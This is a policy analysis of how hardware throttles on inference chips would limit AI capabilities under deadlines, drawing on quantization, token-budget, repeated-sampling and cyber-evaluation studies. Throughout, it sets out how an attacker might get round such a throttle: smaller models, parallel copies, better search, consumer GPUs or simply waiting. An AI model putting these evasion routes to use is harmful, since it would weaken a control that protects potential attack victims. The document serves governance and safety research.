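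*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes that compressed models make. In simulated telecom customer service, a Gemma model scored 66.7% in 16 bits and 65.4% in 4 bits, but the 4-bit version tried to use unavailable tools 2.5 times as often. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When the researchers recalculated the scores allowing only two, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. None of their other seven main combinations of model and setting showed such a gap. An intruder whose failed commands set off alarms can also make few mistakes, so compression might reduce success more in an attack than in a test that allows many errors. The evidence on recovering from errors is mixed. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) found no consistent advantage for either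 8-bit or 4-bit agents.

Very strong compression can also offset its speed gains by making outputs longer. According to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), some heavily compressed models reach an answer early and then keep reasoning for much longer. Liu and colleagues likewise saw longer outputs at 3 bits, especially from the smallest model.

### What it costs to use a smaller model

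An operator would probably need a smaller model to offset a fivefold slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a larger and a smaller version of its V4 model in April 2026, called Pro and Flash. Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion, so Flash needs roughly a quarter of the computation per token.

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares Flash and Pro before their final training. Flash scored 86.9% against Pro's 87.5% on reasoning puzzles, and 57.4% against 64.5% on harder mathematics. The gap was much wider on one test of factual recall, at 30.1% against 55.2%. Switching from Pro to Flash would presumably reduce performance more on dangerous tasks that depend on obscure knowledge than on those that depend on reasoning, although none of these tests measured dangerous knowledge.

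The gap between the finished Pro and Flash models depends on the task. *Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that they differed by at most 2.5 percentage points in software repair when they used the same agent software. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found a clearer difference on a broader set of professional tasks. Pro scored 1554 and Flash 1388, below all four rival open models that the firm listed.

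Switching to Flash may also save less time than the parameter counts suggest. DeepSeek says Flash's reasoning is comparable to Pro's when Flash has a larger thinking budget, but generating the extra tokens offsets some of the time saved. In one comparison in *Terminal Agents*, Flash took 675 seconds per task and Pro took 712.

The capability lost by switching to a smaller model also shrinks over time. By September 2026, DeepSeek had a new small model with a quarter of Pro's active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model's base version is on a par with Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By this measure, an operator who had to switch to a model a quarter of the size would have fallen about five months behind.

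García-Carrasco and colleagues provide the evidence closest to a dangerous task. Their agents had two hours per run to turn the description of a known software flaw into an input that crashes the flawed program. On the six easier tasks, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 14 of 18 runs, nearly as many as the 17 for the 27-billion-parameter version. On the four harder tasks, the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each failed all 12 runs, while the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded once and its successor, Qwen3.6, succeeded four times.

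But faster models are not always weaker. Two other Qwen models have 35 billion parameters but use only 3 billion of them per token. On the hard tasks, each matched the 27-billion-parameter model of its generation, with a median run five to seven times shorter. With only 12 runs per model, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that an operator facing a fivefold slowdown might sometimes switch models and lose little capability.

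The same study shows that slow inference can make a model fail under a deadline. The Qwen3.8 model solved 4 of 12 hard runs in 16 bits and 8 of 12 in 8 bits. The two-hour limit stopped seven of the slower 16-bit version's runs. At least two of the 8-bit version's four extra successes depended on speed, because at the 16-bit pace they would have taken about 7,700 and 7,900 seconds, over the 7,200-second limit. The other two came early enough that speed does not explain them. On the easier tasks, the 8-bit version did worse, succeeding in 13 of 18 runs against 17 for the 16-bit version, so the two tied overall.

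### When an operator would rather wait

A throttle slows the strong model and the weak one by roughly the same factor, so if the strong model was the quicker or cheaper way to get a result before, it normally still is. An operator without a deadline therefore has no new reason to switch to the weak model and can wait for the strong one to finish.

A deadline changes the choice between a strong model and a weak one. In an example with invented numbers, the strong model needs four hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, while the weak one needs one hour and succeeds one time in ten. The example assumes that attempts are independent and that the operator can recognise a success.

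| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to success, normal chip | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Average time to success, fivefold slowdown | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| Chance of success within 10 hours, normal chip | 75% | 65% |
| Chance of success within 10 hours, fivefold slowdown | 0% | 19% |

With unlimited time, the operator keeps the strong model and waits. With only ten hours, the operator switches to the weak model because the throttled strong one cannot complete an attempt in that time, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 19%. If the weak model could never do the task, like the two smallest Qwen models on the hard security tasks, the operator would have to wait for the strong model or give up.

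## Experiments that vary how many tokens a model may spend

When a model has a fixed deadline, a slower chip leaves it with fewer tokens. Researchers can imitate that loss by running a model at full speed and stopping it early. If a normal chip processes 40 million tokens in a day, a run that stops at 5 million shows roughly what the same model would achieve in a day on a chip eight times slower. This works because a slower chip alone does not change the probability of each token. But the method overstates the loss for an agent that often waits for programs or websites, because a slower chip does not lengthen those waits.

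### Capability as a curve over tokens

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. Each model got five runs per task, and each run had a budget of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran the tests twice, once telling the model whether each answer was right and once without telling it. A model could keep submitting new answers. When its working record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

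For each run, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The share of runs that had succeeded by token t gives a curve, S(t), so one set of long runs also yields the score for every smaller budget. The curve is a performance profile like those in Russell and Subramanian's theory, but measured in tokens. For a deadline that allows t tokens at normal speed, and a chip s times slower:

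**loss from the slowdown = S(t) − S(t/s)**

The table shows the average gain in score when the token budget increases from the largest that other evaluators typically use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. A model counts as "still rising" if its score was growing by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the test ended.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Average gain (points) | Models still rising at the end |
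|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 3 of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |

If the gains are spread evenly over each doubling of the budget, an eightfold slowdown under a deadline would lower scores by about 11 points on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. A 600-fold slowdown would lower HealthBench scores by about 0.3 points. These figures are averages, and models differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for FrontierMath, where the sample was only twelve problems.

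HealthBench scores may be flat because the model either knows the medicine or doesn't, although McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that their scoring and agent software could be responsible. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. By that reasoning, a slowdown would hinder a cyberattack more than it would hinder someone seeking a fact the model already knows.

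The paper's gain on TerminalBench is smaller than the one in AISI's own summary of the research because the two start from different token budgets. The summary reports that software engineering scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, while the paper measures from 7.3 million, the equivalent of TerminalBench's longest time limit. Most of the improvement therefore comes between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, and an eightfold slowdown under that time limit would undo all of it.

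Many runs never reached their token limit. The software stopped a run after the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row, and 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback ended that way. On TerminalBench, 34% used all their tokens. If slower hardware lowers the number of tokens a model can spend, it won't affect runs that would have stopped before reaching the lower limit.

At the other extreme, a model can fail almost every time when its budget is just below what it needs. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that had to build simulations of electrical circuits. With 115,000 output tokens, it passed 1 of 48 runs, because it usually used all its tokens before writing anything. With 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. Under a deadline that allowed just enough time for the larger budget, halving the agent's speed would have cut its success rate from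 52% to 2%.

### Cyber tasks keep improving

Cybersecurity is the only field in these experiments that the companies' safety policies treat as a dangerous capability. AISI's narrow cyber tasks are 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string. All ten models McFadyen and colleagues included were still improving on these challenges at 50 million tokens.

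AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports earlier work with the security company Irregular, which found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the score on a smaller set of tasks. If each doubling adds b points, an s-fold slowdown lowers the score by b × log₂(s) points. This loss is the same whether the deadline is a day or a month away, as long as the score is still rising with the budget.

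AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. An eightfold slowdown removes three doublings of the tokens available by the original deadline, which lowers the success rate by 16 points. An attacker's chance of succeeding by that deadline would therefore fall by more than half, from 30% to 14%.

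Slower inference hardware would reduce a model's capabilities on some tasks if it had a deadline. A model solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after its budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the time it takes to use 50 million tokens at normal speed, a model running eight times slower would use only 6.25 million, which is too few to solve any of those tasks.

The same applies to *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network that takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it, and no model in its tests finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attacker with time for 100 million tokens on a normal chip would have time for only 12.5 million on the slowed one.

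Partial progress shrinks less when the token budget is cut. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, for earlier models on the same network, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, again by similar amounts for each doubling. At that rate, a model with 12.5 million tokens would complete about a third fewer steps than with 100 million, though an intruder who gets only two thirds of the way to a database still fails to steal it.

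A floor of 30 million tokens is unlikely to last. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A new model on slowed hardware can therefore outperform an older one running at full speed. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, at least on the narrow cyber tasks, almost every new release gained more from additional tokens than the one before it. The same slowdown therefore lowers a newer model's score by more percentage points, although the score remains higher than the older model's.

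### From tokens to the length of a task

A time horizon is easier to relate to what an attacker can do than a benchmark percentage is. It is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. It found a power law:

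**tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0**

Suppose the number of tokens an agent needs for a task is proportional to the time a person would take, raised to the power b. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, so an agent with an eighth of the tokens has enough for tasks an eighth as long. If b is 0.7, it has enough only for tasks about a twentieth as long.

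AISI's rounded examples point to a much smaller loss. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. Each step takes about a thousand times as many tokens but only 40 to 60 times as much human work. On those figures, an eightfold cut in tokens would shorten the longest task a model could complete only about threefold. This discrepancy is a reason to rely more on AISI's direct estimates of the horizon at different token budgets.

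For the best models at the time, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A sevenfold increase in horizon for 20 times the tokens corresponds to an exponent of about 0.65 (ln 7 ÷ ln 20). For a budget of B million tokens between the two, this gives:

**horizon ≈ 14 hours × (B ÷ 50)^0.65**

The table applies the formula to an attacker whose deadline allows exactly 50 million tokens at normal speed.

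| Slowdown factor | Tokens before the deadline | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 2 | 25 million | 8.9 hours |
| 5 | 10 million | 4.9 hours |
| 8 | 6.25 million | 3.6 hours |
| 20 | 2.5 million | 2 hours |

An eightfold slowdown would thus reduce the horizon from 14 hours to about 3.6 hours. If the attacker waits eight times as long, the model can use all 50 million tokens and the horizon returns to 14 hours. At the 610 tokens per second that agents averaged on TerminalBench, 50 million tokens take about 23 hours, so with the slowdown the attacker would wait almost eight days.

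This calculation is only an illustration, because it draws a line through two estimates, the upper of which is an extrapolation. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest.

The results of individual models are an even better reason for caution. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Mythos Preview would therefore have done just as well on these tasks if a 20-fold slowdown had cut its budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million. The formula was fitted across leading models, and the test was nearly too easy for the strongest of them. A slowdown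 reduces what a model can do by a deadline only on tasks that need more tokens than the slowed model can generate in that time.

### How steep the curve is near the deadline

The exponent of 0.65 applies to one set of cyber tasks, and other work suggests that it can be far higher or lower. METR (2026) describes ability in general as a score plotted against the money, time or tokens used. In its diagrams, the curves for agents flatten sooner than those for humans, which METR believes is accurate for most tasks today.

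In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined where the curves bend in a METR chart of time horizon against spending for software tasks. On each model's curve, he marked a "sweet spot," where the cost per hour of human work replaced is lowest, and a "saturation point," where a 10% rise in spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

These points also help estimate how much a slowdown would shorten the horizon. Below the sweet spot, the horizon grows faster than token use, so an eightfold cut in tokens shortens it more than eightfold. At the saturation point, where the horizon grows as the 0.1 power of token use, the same cut shortens it by only about a fifth (8^0.1 ≈ 1.23). A slowdown would therefore have little effect on an agent that normally gets far more tokens than it needs.

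Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* why the early part of the curve is steep. An agent that writes a larger program has to write more code, just as a human programmer does, and its cost stays at roughly the same fraction of the human's. Greenblatt distinguishes this from spending more and more tokens on a task of the same size, which usually brings diminishing returns. A deadline on slow hardware limits an agent most when the task requires the tokens, because the agent can't skip them.

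Greenblatt also objects to how METR made its curves. Stopping an agent early shows what it had finished by then, which can be much less than it would have achieved had it planned for a small budget. Some models in the METR chart gave no answer until the last possible moment, so their curves stay flat and then jump. *The Last Ones* and the capture-the-flag tasks have a similar weakness as stand-ins for a throttled chip, because an attacker who knows the hardware is slow can tell the agent to hurry.

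Such instructions can work, since the circuit-building agent used its software's reports of the remaining budget to stop in time. Stating a limit made little difference by itself. The agent still passed all four control runs when the instructions named the old limit of 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. Experiments that cut runs off without warning probably overstate how much capability a slowdown removes, though nobody seems to have measured the size of this error on dangerous tasks.

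### What a token budget counts

The budgets are also hard to convert to time because they count input, including the record that an agent rereads at every turn. In one successful run of 153 requests, the circuit-building agent's counted input grew to 164,000 tokens per request. In a typical request, the model wrote only a few hundred tokens and processed only about 2,900 new input tokens, because the server had cached its results for the rest of the input.

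A model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, converts tokens to hours using serving rates of 15,500 tokens per second for prefill (reading) and 145 for decode (writing). At those rates, writing one token takes about as long as reading 107.

Suppose 1% of a 50-million-token budget is output. If the chip had to process all the input from scratch, reading would take 53 minutes and writing 57. A throttle that slowed only decode, the writing stage, eightfold would lengthen the run from 111 minutes to 513, a factor of 4.6. If the server had already stored the results for 95% of the input, reading would take less than three minutes, and the same throttle would lengthen the run 7.7-fold. For an agent whose server reuses earlier work, decode speed therefore determines nearly all of the model's computing time, even though output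 is a tiny part of the budget.

The curves are still valid when token totals include reused input. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives agents 100 million tokens per task, counts this input and argues that doing so moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. Its argument is that an agent's context window limits how much old text each step can carry, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the new tokens. If this is right, an agent slowed eightfold still processes an eighth of the counted tokens in the same time. Converting tokens to hours is less reliable, because 50 million counted tokens could take one agent two hours and another a day.

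### Does computing power at the time of use determine capability?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that what an AI system can do depends increasingly on how much computation it uses for each task, and less on training alone. Governments that identify risky models by their training computation could then miss some. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference computation.

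Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, which reasons before it answers, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes is the model it was developed from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model gained 6 points when using the same number of tokens as the older one, and another 28 points when reasoning for up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the improvement. On two other benchmarks, it accounted for 63% and 92%.

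If those 28 points were spread evenly over the doublings, a deadline that cut the reasoning to an eighth of its length would remove about 17 of them, half of the total improvement. This supports the view that speed is part of a reasoning model's capability. Ord notes in a footnote that needing 100 times more inference can be thought of as a 100-fold slowdown. A model that works at ten times human speed would then work at a tenth of human speed, and a further eightfold slowdown would reduce that to an eightieth.

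Yet Ord's argument also implies that a patient user could get around a throttle. Someone who wants only a few answers, such as information about a chemical or biological weapon, can use far more computation on each one than a company with millions of customers can. Inference can also run in many separate places, which is why Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of data centres to become less effective. A throttle that reached only the largest sites would be less effective for the same reason.

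AISI's costs suggest that the bill would rarely deter such a person. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run on its cyber tasks cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. If an eightfold slowdown made each token eight times as expensive, the average would be about $80. The token limit that minimizes the cost per success would stay the same, because the price of every token would rise by the same factor, so an attacker without a deadline would have no financial reason to give the agent fewer tokens.

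*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument on published benchmark results. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. On a test of graduate-level science, models with a tenth of the training needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million rather than 111,300). Inference can therefore replace training only up to a point. Throttling a model whose score has levelled off on a task would not lower that score much.

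He also found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on a broad set of benchmarks had fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold on a more conservative calculation. Either rate would cancel an eightfold increase in cost within six to eight months. In discussing its own results, AISI likewise concludes that large budgets only a few people can afford today will become widely accessible. A limit on chip performance therefore becomes less restrictive each year unless regulators keep tightening it.

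Lower token prices don't necessarily shorten a run on a throttled chip, though. If tokens get cheaper because electricity or chips cost less, the attacker can afford a longer run but still has to wait for it. Smaller models and more efficient reasoning save time as well as money. On the narrow cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that the output tokens needed for a task of average difficulty fell by about three quarters over the year between the oldest and newest models they tested, which would make up for a fourfold slowdown. On TerminalBench, the saving was only about a third.

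Attackers may not need the newest data-centre chips either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. A throttle in data-centre chips would not affect those cards, so it would delay an attacker who used one by about a year at most, unless the dangerous task needed a model too large for the card.

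### When more tokens make the answer worse

All of these arguments depend on a model doing at least as well with more tokens, which isn't always the case. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) identified tasks on which models' answers got worse the longer they reasoned, in some cases because irrelevant information distracted them. In the safety tests, most but not all of the models behaved much the same however long they reasoned.

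The curves in the AISI study cannot show this effect because McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, so the curves never go down. When they instead counted only the first or last answer of runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct solutions and the scores did not change.

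Where answers get worse with more tokens, a deadline on a slow chip could improve the result by stopping the model before it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The operator of a fast chip can get the same benefit by setting a lower token limit, so slower hardware gives an attacker no new ability. It also removes little ability, since the extra tokens would have made the answers worse. An attacker can avoid this deterioration altogether if a program can tell good answers from bad ones, for example by checking whether an exploit works. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that another language model can often pick out the better answer when no such check exists.

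## Experiments with repeated attempts and search

An operator with slow chips can run more copies of a model and hope that one of them succeeds. Whether many slow runs can replace a fast one depends on how often a single attempt works, whether the operator can recognise a success, and how many of the task's steps have to wait for earlier ones.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

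**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Suppose an agent produces a working exploit in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt takes 15 minutes. In 20 hours it makes 80 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^80, or 80%. On a chip that runs at one eighth of the speed, each attempt takes two hours, so the agent makes only 10 attempts in 20 hours and the chance falls to 18%. Eight such chips running for 20 hours, or one running for 160 hours, would bring the chance back to 80%.

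| Success rate per attempt | 80 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 2% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the number of attempts to an eighth has little effect on the chance of success when most successes come early. When success is very rare, the chance of at least one success is almost proportional to the number of attempts, so it falls to just over an eighth of what it was.

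Extra copies help only if each has time to finish. If an attacker has 20 hours and runs 80 attempts at once, each needing the full 20 hours at normal speed, an eightfold slowdown would leave every attempt only an eighth complete at the deadline. Running 640 copies would not produce a finished attempt either.

In practice, attempts by the same model on the same target are not independent, because the model tends to miss the same clue each time. Suppose an agent can break into one target in ten, with a 20% chance per attempt, and can never break into the other nine. Its average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but against a random target it breaks in 10% of the time with 80 attempts and 9% of the time with 10. The eightfold cut in attempts therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, instead of the 62 points it would if attempts were independent.

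### How far repetition goes

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

Coverage after 250 attempts was only 56% because the chance of success varied widely from problem to problem, as in the example of the ten targets. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the curve exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. Fitting this curve to the two published values gives coverage of about 41% for 31 attempts, roughly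 the number left after an eightfold cut. The throttle would therefore reduce coverage by about 15 percentage points.

Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems when it had 10,000 attempts at each, but every model in the Pythia family still scored zero. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.03%, but it may not be zero. A model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. The term "ultimate capability" is therefore useful only if it assumes a feasible number of attempts.

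Slow hardware is better suited to repeated attempts than to chatbot conversations, because someone who wants 250 attempts at one problem can run them in large batches and does not need any single answer quickly.

### Revising an answer or starting again

A model can revise its last answer instead of starting afresh. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a Google model to do this on competition mathematics. For the same number of answers, revision narrowly beat independent attempts. Spending the whole budget on revisions worked best on easier questions, while harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. They suggest that revision refines an answer already on the right track, whereas fresh attempts explore different approaches.

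A chain of 64 revisions takes eight times as long on a chip with one eighth of the serial speed, no matter how many copies the operator runs. The operator could switch to independent attempts and, on these problems, would lose only the small advantage of revision.

Snell and colleagues also tested beam search, in which a second model scores partial solutions and the program extends only the best ones. They compared it with best-of-n, which makes n complete attempts and keeps the one that a checker rates best. Beam search did better when the compute budget was small. With larger budgets it often did worse, because it found partial solutions that the scoring model rated too highly, such as strings of repetitive steps. Neither method made much progress on the hardest of five difficulty levels.

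Choosing the method to suit the question's difficulty nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the attempts. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), varying how often the scorer runs raised accuracy by up to 3.6% over best-of-n and cut computation by more than half. An operator using plain repetition could therefore offset a two- to fourfold cut in throughput by switching to better search. Better search would not make up for low serial speed, because each round of beam search has to wait for the previous one, and Snell and colleagues allowed up to 40 rounds.

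### Why a checker decides the matter

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, but an operator still has to identify the correct answer to use it. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on competition mathematics from 100 to 10,000, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy with the usual ways of picking an answer, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. An operator with no better way to pick answers could therefore make 99% fewer attempts with little loss of accuracy.

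A computer can check the results of some tasks. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, an agent in a capture-the-flag task either has the hidden string or doesn't, and an attacker can test an exploit by running it on a copy of the target software. But a chemical or biological procedure may need days or weeks of laboratory work to test, and a faster chip does not shorten that. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves that methods with access to a checker or reward make better use of growing computation than methods without one.

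Most checkers make mistakes, though. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied false positives, which are wrong answers that pass the check. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p and is wrong but passes with probability f. If the operator keeps trying until something passes, the accepted answer is right with probability:

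**p ÷ (p + f)**

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more computation cannot raise the limit. With p = 2% and f = 1%, a third of accepted exploits are duds. An attacker who can make 80 attempts and stops at the first exploit that passes gets a working one 61% of the time, compared with 80% with a perfect checker, and a dud 30% of the time. With 10 attempts, the attacker gets a working exploit about 18% of the time and a dud about 9% of the time. The throttle therefore removes less real capability than it would with a perfect checker, and it also makes the attacker less likely to end up with a dud.

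Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on programming problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem with each model, then tested the solutions that passed the ordinary tests against a much more thorough set. These solutions failed the thorough tests more often when they came from weaker models. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero.

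An attacker who does best with five attempts loses nothing if a slower chip allows 10 attempts instead of 80. This may be common where mistakes have serious consequences, for instance when a failed exploit alerts the target's defenders.

A later paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often than weaker models' do. This finding and the earlier one can both be true. In an invented example, a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and half of its errors pass, while a weak model is wrong 80% of the time and a tenth of its errors pass. If every correct answer passes, about 5% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, against 29% of the weak model's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also warns that adding more AI judges can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots. The number of judges an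 operator can run is therefore a poor measure of how well they check.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens in one long run with splitting them equally among ten runs. From the runs behind their token-budget curves, they calculated how often the long run would solve a task and how often at least one of the ten shorter runs would. The table gives averages over six frontier models at the largest token total tested. The last column shows roughly how many tokens each of the ten runs needed before ten runs did better than one.

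| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain (points) | Tokens needed per short run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 0.5 to 1 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 0.9 to 1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3 million |

In the first two benchmarks, the model answers questions without tools. In the other three, the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, so a file it edits stays edited. Splitting the tokens raised scores by 19 to 28 points on the first two benchmarks and by 3 to 6 points on the other three.

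At these totals, an operator could, on average, fully make up for a tenfold slowdown by running ten times as many copies. With fewer tokens, the extra copies would not be enough. Agents averaged roughly 610 tokens per second on TerminalBench, so a full-speed run that computes the whole time uses 2.2 million tokens in an hour. Eight copies slowed eightfold use 275,000 each, for the same total. But on this benchmark, ten runs solve more tasks than one only when the total reaches 5 to 10 million tokens, so the single fast run should do better here.

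The gain from splitting one long run into several short ones also shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. That benchmark had only twelve problems, but Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on TerminalBench. If the trend continues, running extra copies of a model will become a poorer substitute for running one copy faster.

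The large gains on the two question sets are harder to use in practice. Ten answers to a medical question are useful only if somebody can tell which is best, and these benchmarks are the ones with no automatic check outside the laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model as judge, but the chance of a judging error grows with the number of attempts, as the chance of success does. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

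Grading errors hardly affected the result on Humanity's Last Exam. Measured against two stronger judges, the original judge wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which would add at most 0.5 points over ten attempts. HealthBench scores were much noisier. About 17% of the rechecked answers scored more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. But one success in ten attempts is enough to count, so scores that are too high affect the result more than scores that are too low, and the 28-point gain may be an overestimate.

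Some developers already use parallel runs to save time. *KARL* (2026) describes a document-search system that runs several copies of an agent at once, because longer sequential runs would keep the user waiting. A final step receives the copies' short answers and can combine them. With five copies, that step produced a better answer than any of the five in 23.7% of cases on one benchmark. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), small web-browsing agents gained more than 20 points from using four runs instead of one, although the four runs used four times as much computation.

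### Copies that share their work

The copies in these experiments worked alone, but copies in real use can exchange notes. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model 12 difficult, automatically scored tasks, with 12 hours for each task. They compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members had separate workspaces but could post to a shared forum.

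The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest difference was in translating a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Work that looks sequential can therefore sometimes be divided, if agents can build on each other's findings. But a single team of 100 scored lower than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

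For lone agents, the returns to repetition fell quickly. The best of 50 achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents brought. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

**expected best of n ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln n)**

By this formula, cutting the number of agents from 100 to 12 or 13 lowers the expected best score by about 0.8σ. One of the 12 tasks was to build an exploit for a web browser, scored from 0 to 16. Lone agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so an eightfold cut in throughput would lower the expected best score by about 0.6 points. The drop would be even smaller for a model whose scores vary little between runs.

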